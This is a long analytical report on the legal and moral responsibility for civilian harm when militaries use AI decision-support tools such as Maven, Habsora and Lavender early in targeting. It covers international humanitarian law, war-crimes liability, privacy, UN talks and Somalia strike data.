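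CENTCOM and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which also draws on Bloomberg. CENTCOM has added more public information and stricter rules for refreshing planned targets. These changes support Albergotti's view that software could have caught the error, since a tool that searched the web might well have found the school. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so a person has to change the entry for any building it flags. No one changed the school's entry after the analyst's note in 2019.

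## Whether early-stage use limits legal exposure

If the reported 2019 note shows that an American analyst had recorded the Minab building as a school, the United States can hardly argue that it had no practical way of finding out. But the claim that early-stage use of AI limits legal exposure assumes that legal responsibility attaches to the later decision to attack, so earlier mistakes matter much less. This is true under some rules but not others. Early-stage use can also affect the risk of breaking a rule differently from the risk of being held liable for it.

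### Which rules bind Israel and the United States

Most of the detailed rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Neither Israel nor the United States has joined it, but both must obey customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they consider them legally binding. According to Michael Schmitt's 2024 analysis for the Lieber Institute, both countries accept the protocol's definition of a military objective as an accurate statement of custom. Just Security regards the precautions in Article 57 as binding custom, while Wolf calls the duty to verify targets only "likely" custom, both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups.

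Lawyers disagree about whether customary international law requires states to review new weapons, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions does. Israel and the United States are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy, but neither has joined the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

### Who has to verify a target

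Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify targets as far as feasible. This covers a commander who approves a strike and an officer who chooses its weapon and timing. It is less clear whether it covers an analyst who nominates a building or a technician who sets the minimum score for inclusion on an AI tool's list of possible targets.

Analysts are arguably excluded from this part of Article 57, because they may not know whether anyone will ever attack the building, and the IDF itself separates intelligence analysis from target planning. When Switzerland joined the protocol in 1982, it declared that this part bound only officers commanding a battalion or a larger unit. But Switzerland later withdrew the declaration, and it would hardly have needed one if the text already excluded junior staff.

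Wolf argues for a broader reading based on the rule's purpose. A mistake can turn a civilian into a target when a military decides which groups it may attack, chooses how to recognise their members, applies that method, or locates a particular person. Carelessness at any of these points can undo good work at the others. In his example, analysts gather extra evidence before concluding that a factory is a military objective, but pilots then have to bomb from too high to tell it from similar civilian factories. He concludes that the duty applies wherever a mistake could make an attack on civilians more likely.

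He also cites a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. The committee wrote that a commander must set up "an effective intelligence gathering system" to collect and evaluate information about potential targets. Its report, which is not a court judgment, treats intelligence work as part of the commander's own duty. Even if the technician has no personal duty under Article 57, the commander must still make sure that someone sets the threshold with care.

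Using AI only at the early stage can still reduce the risk of a breach, because it leaves time for others to correct the tool's mistakes. But since the duty is to do everything feasible, a later check does not excuse a military from taking an easy precaution earlier, such as linking two databases. A military may reasonably choose where to concentrate its effort when an early check and a late one would catch the same mistakes, but not when the later reviewers all depend on the record that needed correcting.

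### What counts as feasible

"Feasible" usually means practicable or practically possible, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. A military may therefore weigh the disadvantages of a precaution, whereas no military disadvantage can excuse a deliberate attack on civilians. Wolf reads the term to mean that a precaution is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, the need for extra staff, danger to troops or the escape of real targets.

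For example, in the invented town of 100,000 adults, raising the scoring tool's minimum score from 60 to 80 took 4,410 civilians off the list, but also 600 fighters. A commander may count leaving out those fighters as a military disadvantage, but someone has to estimate both numbers before anyone can weigh them.

For this reason, Wolf first recommends establishing how often a tool flags the wrong people. Suppose it lists 1,000 people. Halving the errors would take 100 civilians off the list if 20% of those listed are civilians, but five if 1% are. The law could require an expensive improvement in the first case but not in the second. If a tool's error rate is extremely high and its users do not correct the mistakes, Wolf thinks relying on it may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which is always unlawful.

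Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a military that chooses a fast, AI-enabled method cannot use the resulting lack of time to excuse skipping checks. Wolf, however, counts slower operations as a military disadvantage. The two views are compatible if delay counts only when it would cause a real military loss. A rocket launcher about to drive away is a reason to hurry, but a long list of names that software produced overnight is not. The treaty does not mention self-imposed time pressure, so the Human Rights Watch position is an interpretation. It is sensible, because otherwise a military could reduce its legal duties by working faster.

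### What a commander must know about a tool

Commanders do not have to understand a tool's code, just as they do not have to know how a radar processes signals. But Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker can meet the duties to verify targets and limit harm only if it can foresee with sufficient confidence how a tool will perform in the circumstances where it is used. It adds that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a tool meant for another.

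The commander or their staff would need to know how often the tool is wrong, under what conditions it has been tested, how old its data are and which sources it has already used. Without the error rate, they cannot judge how much checking a suggestion needs.

Confining AI to the early stage can make this knowledge harder to get. A commander who doesn't know that a tool was involved, as was reportedly true of senior Israeli commanders, has no reason to ask about its error rate. This becomes more likely with each stage between the tool and the decision, unless the file records how the target was first found.

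### Schmitt's defence and the replies to it

Schmitt sees nothing inherently unlawful in Habsora or Lavender. He argues that they can help a force meet its duty to verify targets because they gather information an analyst might miss and update it faster than people can. He also suggests that failing to use them could sometimes breach the duty to take precautions.

This follows from the meaning of "feasible". If a force has a reliable tool that would quickly show that a barracks has become a clinic, consulting it is a feasible precaution, so the law does not favour manual work for its own sake. But the argument supports using a tool to check targets much more strongly than using it to find more of them. The argument also depends on the tool's accuracy, as Schmitt acknowledges.

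Schmitt also thinks that critics of the reported 20-second reviews looked at one step in isolation, and that a fair assessment would have to cover how Lavender produced its output and what other people did with it afterwards. He is right that the law judges the whole process, but for the same reason, defenders cannot show that an attack was lawful just by listing the later steps. Schmitt himself called reports that some analysts accepted whatever the systems generated "especially troubling".

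Other critics doubt that supporting a legal judgement is so different from making one. El Johari, in *Israel's use of Military AI-systems in the occupied territories of Palestine*, cites Woodcock's argument that decision-support systems shape legal reasoning by filtering, organising and weighing information. On this view, a commander can be formally in charge while the software influences what seems proportionate. Schmitt answers that people in combat often distrust machines, and that commanders are especially reluctant to give up control. Experiments have found both excessive trust and excessive distrust, so neither side can rely on a general rule about how people behave.

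### Doubt, constant care and proportionality

The protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. A similar presumption protects places that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Human Rights Watch argued in its 2024 document on Israel's digital tools that scoring a whole population creates the opposite presumption, because the software marks people as suspected fighters for behaviour that may be innocent.

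A score does not change anyone's legal status, and a reviewer may treat it as one piece of evidence. But if reviewers approve every high score unless the file contains proof that the person is a civilian, they have reversed the presumption of civilian status. That presumption applies only when someone has a doubt. The Minab record reportedly listed the school as military, so reviewers who trusted it had no doubt. Software can also hide doubt if it displays "probably a store" as a plain red square.

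The duty of constant care is broader than the duty to verify, which concerns attacks. Article 57 requires forces to take constant care to spare civilians in all "military operations". The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol interprets this term as including any activity that armed forces carry out with a view to combat, which would cover developing targets. Just Security also takes the view that the duty applies throughout planning and execution. The duty therefore applies even when an AI tool is used early in the process. But it does not specify what an analyst must do on a given day, so a breach is difficult to prove.

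The rule of proportionality gives more support to the claim that early-stage use limits legal exposure. By the official account, neither Habsora nor Lavender estimates civilian deaths, so the commander has to weigh them against the military advantage. But the commander's view of both depends on earlier intelligence. Killing a man seems more valuable if he is listed as the commander of a rocket unit, and bombing a building seems harmless if it is listed as empty. Just Security notes that an officer who believed the Minab school was an unoccupied military building might have expected few civilian casualties. The strike would then have looked proportionate, and the legal question would be whether the officer had done enough to check the facts.

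Early-stage tools can also affect where an attack takes place. *+972* reported on "Where's Daddy?", a tool that alerted operators when a suspect reached his home. The tool supplied only a location, but Wolf observes that striking people at home appears to increase civilian harm. Whoever decided that the software should watch for suspects at home therefore helped determine who else would be present during a strike. A separate part of Article 57 requires attackers to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm.

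### Whether the tools need a weapons review

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Mimran and Dahan think Habsora, Lavender and Fire Factory should undergo this review because "means of warfare" includes equipment and systems that facilitate military operations.

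Mimran and Dahan propose a three-step review. Reviewers would first look for a treaty or customary rule that specifically restricts the tool, then consider whether using it might break more general rules, such as those protecting the environment. Finally, they would apply the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision that refers to "the principles of humanity" and the demands of public conscience. Mimran and Dahan find no specific ban on military AI, and they think Habsora and Fire Factory do not directly violate the general prohibitions because the two systems only support decisions.

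The main proponents of the claim that these tools work at an early stage also call them means of warfare. The two positions are consistent, since software that works early can still have a large effect on attacks. But if the tools are means of warfare, their proponents cannot cite that early role as a reason to exempt them from legal scrutiny.

The argument against reviewing these systems as weapons is that a database cannot injure anyone. Armies do not review maps or filing cabinets as weapons, and if every program that helped plan an attack needed a review, lawyers would have to examine most of a military's computers. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2024 that digital tools "are not military weapons", but it was not arguing against reviews and added that the laws of war restrict how forces use the tools. El Johari agrees that Lavender is not a weapon in itself, but wants a review because the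 system generates recommendations for attacks.

The opposing view is convincing for a general-purpose database, which is how the IDF describes Lavender, but weaker for software that scores people or nominates targets. Article 36 covers methods of warfare as well as weapons, and scoring a population to decide whom to investigate and perhaps attack could reasonably count as a method.

Israel can also argue that Article 36 does not bind it. Mimran and Dahan acknowledge the dispute over whether the article reflects customary law and point instead to the UN Human Rights Committee, which considers legal reviews of weapons part of protecting the right to life. The committee's interpretations are influential but not binding. The United States has required these reviews as national policy since 1974, but that does not settle whether intelligence software counts as a weapon.

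A review might not achieve much anyway. El Johari cites experts who told a 2023 British parliamentary inquiry that few states were able to carry out these reviews. Nobody supervises them internationally, and states do not have to publish the results. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the inquiry that proportionality depends so much on context that he was not sure how anyone could design representative tests for it.

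A tool can also change after its review, so El Johari cites a proposal by Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders to repeat the review throughout the tool's life. If lawyers had approved Lavender with strict criteria before the war, their approval would not have covered the looser criteria that officers reportedly used in the war's first weeks.

### The responsibility of the state

A state is legally responsible for what its armed forces and intelligence agencies do, whichever stage of targeting they work on. Schmitt points out that this holds even when soldiers exceed their authority. He cites Article 7 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a 2001 text by a UN commission of lawyers that largely reflects customary international law. If Israeli officers skipped checks that IDF regulations required, Israel would still be responsible for any unlawful attack that followed. It therefore could not avoid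 responsibility by arguing, as Elliott suggests, that the tools were well designed but badly used.

A state is responsible for its analyst's error only if the state also broke a rule, such as the duty to verify. But dividing the work between agencies gives it little protection. The Defense Intelligence Agency and CENTCOM both belong to the United States, so a correct note in one American system is evidence that a feasible check existed, even if nobody who approved the strike had seen it.

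A state is much less likely to be held liable for a breach than to commit one, because international courts generally need a state's consent to hear a case against it. Governments sometimes settle through diplomacy instead. The United States did so, without a court order, after the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It apologised and agreed to pay $28 million to the Chinese government and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, according to the committee that reviewed NATO's campaign.

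States must also investigate credible allegations of serious violations. Just Security argues that the Minab strike triggered this duty whether or not the president accepted responsibility. Mimran and Dahan warn that when an AI system cannot explain its output, investigators may struggle to establish what went wrong, and the same mistake may recur. This problem arises even if the system only suggested the target.

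### When a mistaken attack is unlawful

Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake about a target violates the rule of distinction. On one view, attacking a civilian object is a violation whatever the attacker believed. On the American view, an attacker complies with the rule by acting on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful. Just Security describes both positions.

Suppose staff have watched a disused barracks for a week and checked it again that morning, but a homeless family enters through a tunnel an hour before the strike. The attack is a violation on the first view but not on the American one. If the staff had not looked at the building for seven years, the attack would probably be a violation on both views, because their belief that no civilians were inside would not be reasonable. Skipping a feasible check is a separate breach on either view.

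Just Security finds the Minab strike hard to reconcile with the duty to verify, because the missiles hit a fixed site whose use was publicly visible. This argument is persuasive even though the inquiry's findings are unpublished, because the main uncertainty is who failed to check the site's use and why.

A belief based partly on an AI tool's suggestion can be reasonable if the force has tested the tool and someone has checked the suggestion. It is hard to call a belief reasonable if it depends on a score that nobody has questioned.

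### Why a breach may lead to no conviction

A war crime requires more than a breach of the laws of war. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects, and the accused must normally have acted with intent and knowledge. Someone who honestly believed that a school was a barracks lacks the necessary knowledge, even if the belief was careless.

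Some courts have accepted less than intent. In the Galić case, the Yugoslav tribunal held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly, which means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway. Negligence does not meet either standard.

The difference could matter for a tool with a known error rate. An officer might approve 1,000 names without reading the files, knowing that about 100 are wrong. A prosecutor could argue that he knew he was sending forces to attack civilians. His lawyer would answer that he believed each person was probably a fighter and never meant to attack a civilian. That defence is stronger under the Rome Statute than under a test of recklessness. Under either, the case would depend on what the officer knew and ignored, and hardly at all on how early the tool was used.

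Just Security judged that the apparent error at Minab fell well short of intent, because nobody in the targeting chain seemed to have known that the building was a school. If true, the later allegation that senior officers bypassed warnings about old intelligence is evidence that they knew of a risk, but a general warning does not show that anyone knew the building was a school. An international trial is also unlikely, since neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute.

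Commanders can also be convicted under command responsibility, which makes them criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their control. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders can be liable if they "should have known" about the crimes. Just Security instead gives the Statute's test for civilian superiors, who must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. Even the lower standard for military commanders may not help a prosecutor, because the subordinates must first have committed a crime, and an honest mistake is usually not a war crime.

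According to Just Security, dereliction of duty under American military law is a more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it, but would not have to prove intent to hit a school. The charge could apply to an officer who was responsible for updating the record and failed to do so, even though the failure happened years before the strike. But the law covers only uniformed service members, so a civilian analyst or a contractor's engineer generally could not be charged under it.

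The more people share the work, the harder it is to convict any of them. One person records the wrong label, another sets a threshold, a third summarises the file, a lawyer reviews the summary and a commander approves it. All five may have been a little careless, but their combined carelessness does not amount to criminal intent by any one of them. Each can also say they relied on somebody else to check.

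After the Belgrade bombing, the committee that reviewed NATO's campaign concluded that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also considered it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one intelligence officer and reprimanded six managers. The United States apologised and paid compensation, but the committee recommended no criminal investigation.

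AI involves more people in targeting, including developers and those who label the training data. Mimran and Dahan oppose criminal liability for designers because the military commander makes the final decision. That is sensible for ordinary mistakes, but under the Rome Statute a person can be guilty of assisting a crime if they act in order to facilitate it. A developer who deliberately designed a tool to list civilians for attack could therefore be liable even if the tool was used only in intelligence gathering.

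Early-stage use therefore reduces the risk of conviction for most people who work with the tools. It does not make an attack on a misidentified family lawful, and it could make such attacks more likely. The flight-task experiment on accountability suggests that analysts who expect no consequences may check less carefully.

### Privacy and mass data collection

Some duties apply to intelligence gathering itself, so using a tool only at that stage is not a defence. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, any interference must be necessary and proportionate to its purpose.

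Human Rights Watch argues that Israel's tools depend on data from systematic surveillance of everyone in Gaza, some of it collected before the war. One system, which monitored the evacuation of northern Gaza, reportedly tracked more than a million phones, close to the total of about 1.04 million active mobile subscriptions in Gaza before October 2023.

Collecting data can put people at risk even if nobody nominates them as targets. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website, where the military had apparently published it by mistake. The data included population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza and the surnames of the largest extended families in each.

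El Johari applies human rights law to Blue Wolf, a facial recognition system that Israeli forces use on Palestinians in the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Under that law, such surveillance must have a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, and it must be necessary and proportionate. The authorities have to choose the least intrusive method that would work, so finding a few suspects does not by itself justify scanning everyone. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights by using facial recognition against him. The judgment does not bind Israel, but it shows how a court might assess such surveillance.

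Israel has several possible defences. Human Rights Watch accepts that the meaning of arbitrary interference may be different during a war, when the laws of war take priority. The Fourth Geneva Convention also allows an occupying power to take measures of control and security. Knowing where civilians are can help an army avoid them. These arguments are stronger for data that a force collects for a specific wartime purpose than for years of surveillance of an entire population. Israel has also denied that the covenant applies outside its territory, a position the International Court of Justice rejected in 2004.

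People in Gaza would have difficulty enforcing their right to privacy. El Johari notes that human rights treaties, unlike the laws of war, often let individuals complain to an international body, but Israel has not accepted the covenant's complaints procedure. A breach of privacy also would not make a later attack unlawful, because a fighter whom analysts found through illegal surveillance is still a lawful target.

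### International talks in late 2026

By late 2026, no international talks had produced binding rules for AI decision-support systems. The most advanced talks, on autonomous weapons, took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a review conference ended on 21 November without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient.

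The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft a text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the agreed wording was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". States will decide only after the drafting whether the text will be binding. The Swiss chair called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

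Even a binding text on autonomous weapons might not cover Habsora or Lavender, because people decide whether to attack the targets. Here the claim that the tools are used at an early stage has a legal effect, because it keeps them outside the category that most governments want to regulate.

A separate set of UN talks covers military AI more generally. States held informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 under a General Assembly resolution, and Human Rights Watch called there for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI. A month later, *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) described recent UN discussions as a new forum on the subject. In the autumn the UN adopted a resolution on military AI, sponsored by South Korea and the Netherlands, for the third year running, according to the South Korean government's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military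 for third year* (2026). Such resolutions do not create binding rules. Governments have also made voluntary commitments at summits on responsible military AI, but Human Rights Watch argues that their general language about responsibility obscures duties that states already have.

The existing rules therefore remain the main legal test of these tools.

| Rule | Does early-stage use help? | Condition |
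|---|---|---|
| Verifying the target | Partly | Later checks can correct the tool's mistakes, and nobody has skipped a feasible check earlier |
| Presumption of civilian status | Only slightly | The file shows any doubt, and reviewers look for reasons to approve as well as to reject |
| Constant care | No | The duty covers preparation for combat as well as the attack |
| Proportionality | Partly | The commander makes the judgement, using facts that someone has adequately checked |
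| Weapons review | Uncertain | The tool is a general database and does not nominate targets; the customary status of the rule is also in dispute |
| State responsibility | No | The state answers for its forces and agencies at every stage, if there is a breach |
| War crimes | Yes, against conviction | The person did not know the target was civilian and, under some courts' tests, was not reckless |
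| Command responsibility | Often, against conviction | Subordinates committed no crime, or the commander had no reason to know of one |
| Dereliction of duty (US) | No, for service members | A service member neglected a duty, however early |
| Privacy | No | The breach can occur when a state collects the data |
| Possible rules on autonomous weapons | Probably | A person really decides on each attack, and states do not widen the scope of the talks |

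## Moral responsibility and harm to civilians

A careless analyst can be morally to blame for an attack on a misidentified family even when no court could convict anyone, because moral blame does not depend on a treaty's definition of intent. The early-stage claim assumes that responsibility attaches to the later decision to attack. For the claim to succeed, this must be true of moral as well as legal responsibility.

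### The moral case for early-stage use

Someone who could have refused to attack, and attacked anyway, has made a decision. Software may have suggested the target, but it could not order the strike. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) describes a similar defense of autonomous weapons by the philosopher Deane Baker, who holds that such weapons reflect their users' intentions and that humans always make the decision to kill. His argument is easier to accept for Habsora and Lavender because, by the IDF's account, a person approves each attack.

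The user of a search tool also chooses what to do with the results. Elliott strongly criticises how the IDF used its tools, but he compares them to a specialised search engine and does not consider them necessarily immoral. He thinks they could be useful if enough analysts investigated each suggestion.

Better-sorted information may also save lives. If software draws planners' attention to a trader's lease on a warehouse, they can attack at night, when the trader is probably away. Cox, the former US military lawyer, argued in a comment on Elliott's article that the IDF may have adopted its technology because it cares about the law, and that better targeting can reduce harm to civilians. If better targeting does reduce that harm, refusing to use a tool that improves it could be morally wrong.

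Authority to reject a target file is not enough to make an officer able to refuse it. The officer may see nothing wrong with the file, as may have happened before the Minab strike. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) argues that some systems reduce a person's involvement to a "nominal input" without legal or moral reflection.

Holding one person responsible for an attack also does not make others less responsible. Suppose an analyst carelessly lists a bakery as a weapons store, and a commander orders the attack without reading the file. The commander is to blame for not reading it, but the analyst was still careless. Now suppose the commander reads everything and asks for new photographs, which show only sacks and lorries. The commander has acted reasonably, and most of the blame falls on the analyst. So the moral premise fails as a general rule. Commanders must answer for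 their decisions, but they may deserve less blame than someone who made a mistake years earlier.

### Who decides what reviewers see

Dorsey and Moffett (2026), in *Warification and the Illusion of Precision*, agree that relying on AI does not absolve commanders. But they argue that when an algorithm flags a building as a possible military objective, it shapes the human decision as well as informing it. In political science, agenda-setting is the power to determine which options others consider.

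Software that selects buildings for review can distribute much of the risk to civilians before any reviewer makes a decision. For example, it might pick 50 of a district's 10,000 buildings. The reviewers can reject any of the 50, but they will probably never discuss the other 9,950. Only the families in the 50 buildings then depend on the reviewers to catch any mistake.

Defenders can reply that human analysts always set the agenda, and often did it badly. In Vietnam, as Renic and Schwarz recount, American forces treated anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothing as a potential enemy. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) similarly argues that flawed data and inadequate testing are reasons to reject an autonomous weapon only if human soldiers' biases and training are less of a problem. He also puts the burden of proof on the state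 that wants to use the weapon.

This reply shows that agenda-setting is older than AI, but that does not excuse the people who do it. Analysts who chose 50 buildings by hand were responsible for their choice. With software, much of that responsibility passes to whoever sets the selection criteria, as members of Unit 8200 reportedly did for Lavender.

An analyst's mistaken theory about clothing affects only the files that analyst handles, while a rule that developers write into a program applies to everyone in the database. However, a military can test a program on old cases and correct it everywhere at once, which is harder to do with the habits of a hundred analysts. Software could therefore make it easier to supervise how a military chooses whom to investigate, provided that someone outside the unit examines the criteria.

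### When many people share the work

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome. In targeting, this problem makes moral blame as hard to assign as criminal liability.

Dividing the work can also change how people behave. Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied mass violence in the 1970s. Kelman thought people lose their inhibitions against violence when an authority approves it, when their part in it becomes routine, and when they stop seeing the victims as human. An analyst who merges telephone records all day may not feel that she is helping to kill anyone. The commander may feel that he is only confirming what the experts have established.

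Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers. The early-stage claim makes this more likely because it directs attention to the commander who approves the attack, who may not know that an algorithm was involved.

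An army could address both problems by making a named person responsible for each stage. A technician would answer for the threshold, an analyst for the evidence and a commander for the attack. Thompson himself defended holding individual officials responsible for what they contributed. The IDF's procedure, with its separate intelligence and operational approvals, already partly does this.

Naming the people responsible for a strike helps only if the records show what they and their tools did. On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said computer vision had helped identify targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally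 and sent his family a letter of condolence.

Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when journalists asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. If the military cannot tell whether it used AI in a strike, it cannot hold anyone responsible for how they set up the tool.

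Better records are possible. According to the same investigation, the US agency that handles satellite imagery has created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. If that notice stayed in the target's file, investigators would at least know which intelligence to examine first.

The named people would also need the power to refuse. If a general orders a junior technician to lower a threshold, making her responsible for the result creates another moral crumple zone, because she would take the blame for a decision she had little control over.

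### Whether AI expands killing and makes it colder

Renic and Schwarz think the moral danger goes beyond the question of whom to blame. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that calm, systematic violence has produced some of history's worst atrocities, in response to defenders of autonomous weapons, who often point out that machines feel no rage or fear. In *Inhuman-in-the-loop* (2023), they extend the argument to Habsora, a system that leaves the decision to people: "Target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome of such systems."

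Their examples mostly predate the current AI tools. In Vietnam, American leaders measured success by the number of enemy dead, which encouraged soldiers to kill suspects and count them as enemies. The later American drone programme began by targeting senior terrorists, but its standards slipped as the killing became routine. President Obama said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms.

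An American intelligence source told a journalist that a hunted person became "just a 'selector' to an analyst", meaning an identifier such as a telephone number. Analysts eventually stopped using the person's name. The source thought this dehumanised people before anyone asked whether it was legitimate to kill them. If so, intelligence work can weaken moral restraint even when someone other than the analyst decides whether to kill.

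These cases also show that armies can kill coldly and on a large scale without AI, as Renic and Schwarz acknowledge. Heller, replying to them about autonomous weapons, asks why the coldness should matter if fewer civilians die. He doubts that compassion makes human soldiers safer, since they also bring fear, anger and prejudice. He says he would oppose autonomous weapons unless they could comply with the laws of war better than people do.

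Much of this disagreement depends on numbers. If the error rate is the share of nominations that are wrong, then:

wrong nominations = nominations × error rate

A tool that halves the error rate but makes ten times as many nominations produces five times as many wrong ones. In the invented figures below, reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors and the force attacks all the remaining targets.

| | Without the tool | With the tool, longer list | With the tool, same list length |
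|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Error rate | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong nominations | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Wrongful attacks after review | 2 | 10 | 1 |

Reviewers would have to catch 96 per cent of the errors in the longer list, while handling ten times as many files, to keep wrongful attacks at two. If the extra work meant that they caught only half the errors, there would be 25 wrongful attacks, even though the developer could correctly advertise the tool as twice as accurate.

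Defenders can point out that correct nominations also rise, from 90 to 950, so there are fewer mistakes for each fighter found. This matters if killing the additional fighters brings a comparable military benefit. It may not, because a force that already knows its most important enemies will mostly find minor ones as the list grows. Elliott notes that, according to the press reports, Habsora helped track down "relatively junior" militants in their family homes.

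The last column supports another reply, that commanders decide how many targets to list. The same tool halves wrongful attacks if they keep the list at its old length. An Israeli intelligence source quoted in *Algorithms of War* (Shehabi and Lubin, 2024) similarly described civilian deaths as a choice. He said that "everything is intentional" and that when a three-year-old girl is killed at home, someone in the army has decided that her death was acceptable in order to hit a target.

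The number of American strikes in Somalia has also varied by president. Barack Obama launched 48 in eight years. Donald Trump set an annual record of 63 in 2019, Joe Biden launched 51 in four years, and Trump had launched 96 in 2025 by November, according to figures quoted by Common Dreams. Project Maven expanded while Biden was in office, so access to AI did not by itself keep the number of strikes high.

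Commanders set targeting policy, but an AI tool can make new policies possible. A general cannot get 1,000 target nominations a day from analysts who can produce only 100. A commander who uses AI to lengthen the target list is therefore responsible for the extra mistakes that result, even if each reviewer does a reasonable job. People who develop and sell a tool mainly for its speed can foresee this use, so they share some of the responsibility.

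If the scale of targeting is a policy choice, commanders can limit it. They could cap nominations at the number that reviewers can examine properly, or stop using a tool after a serious mistake. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson (2026) complains that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. The campaign group Article 36, in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, wants to go further and halt the use of AI to generate targets.

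### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

There is little public data for testing whether AI used early in the targeting process spares civilians. In an analysis published for Airwars in November 2026, Shabibi compared American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Project Maven's object detectors arrived at an air base there. The developers had first trained the detectors on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

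| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

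The change in the rate is less certain because the numbers are small. About nine strikes harmed civilians in the first period and a little over 30 in the second. If the risk per strike had stayed the same, a difference in the rate this large would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time.

American policy also changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Shabibi adds that officers lower in the chain of command gained the power to approve strikes and that the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths without AI.

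The looser rules took effect nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period already includes some of their effects. Comparing three periods would be more informative: before March 2017, from March to December 2017, and after Maven arrived. The middle period might be too short for a firm conclusion, but it would help separate the effects of the new rules from those of the new software.

Reviewers may also have been careless. In 2018, after Maven's arrival, an American drone strike killed a Somali woman and her daughter. A Pentagon inquiry acknowledged the deaths (Pulitzer Center, 2023). A drone pilot and strike analyst who served in Somalia that year said there was "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes", according to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*. If his account is typical, the later checks were too weak to correct many early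 mistakes, whether a person or a detector made them.

Counts of civilian deaths depend on who compiles them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which originally gathered much of the data from before 2019, estimated that American action in Somalia had killed between 10 and 58 civilians. When Airwars took over the records, it raised the estimate to between 71 and 139. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* later put the number of deaths since 2007 at 91 to 167, counting only incidents with fair or confirmed evidence. Shabibi's minimum figures for his two periods add up to 104, which exceeds Airwars' minimum of 91 for the whole campaign, so he probably used broader criteria.

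Other countries may also have carried out some of the strikes. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* (2024) found that Airwars' count of American strikes rose from 20 in 2022 to 47 in 2023, while the number the United States acknowledged went only from 13 to 15. Turkey may have carried out some of the unacknowledged strikes. This example is from later years, but it shows how a change in attribution can look like a change in American conduct.

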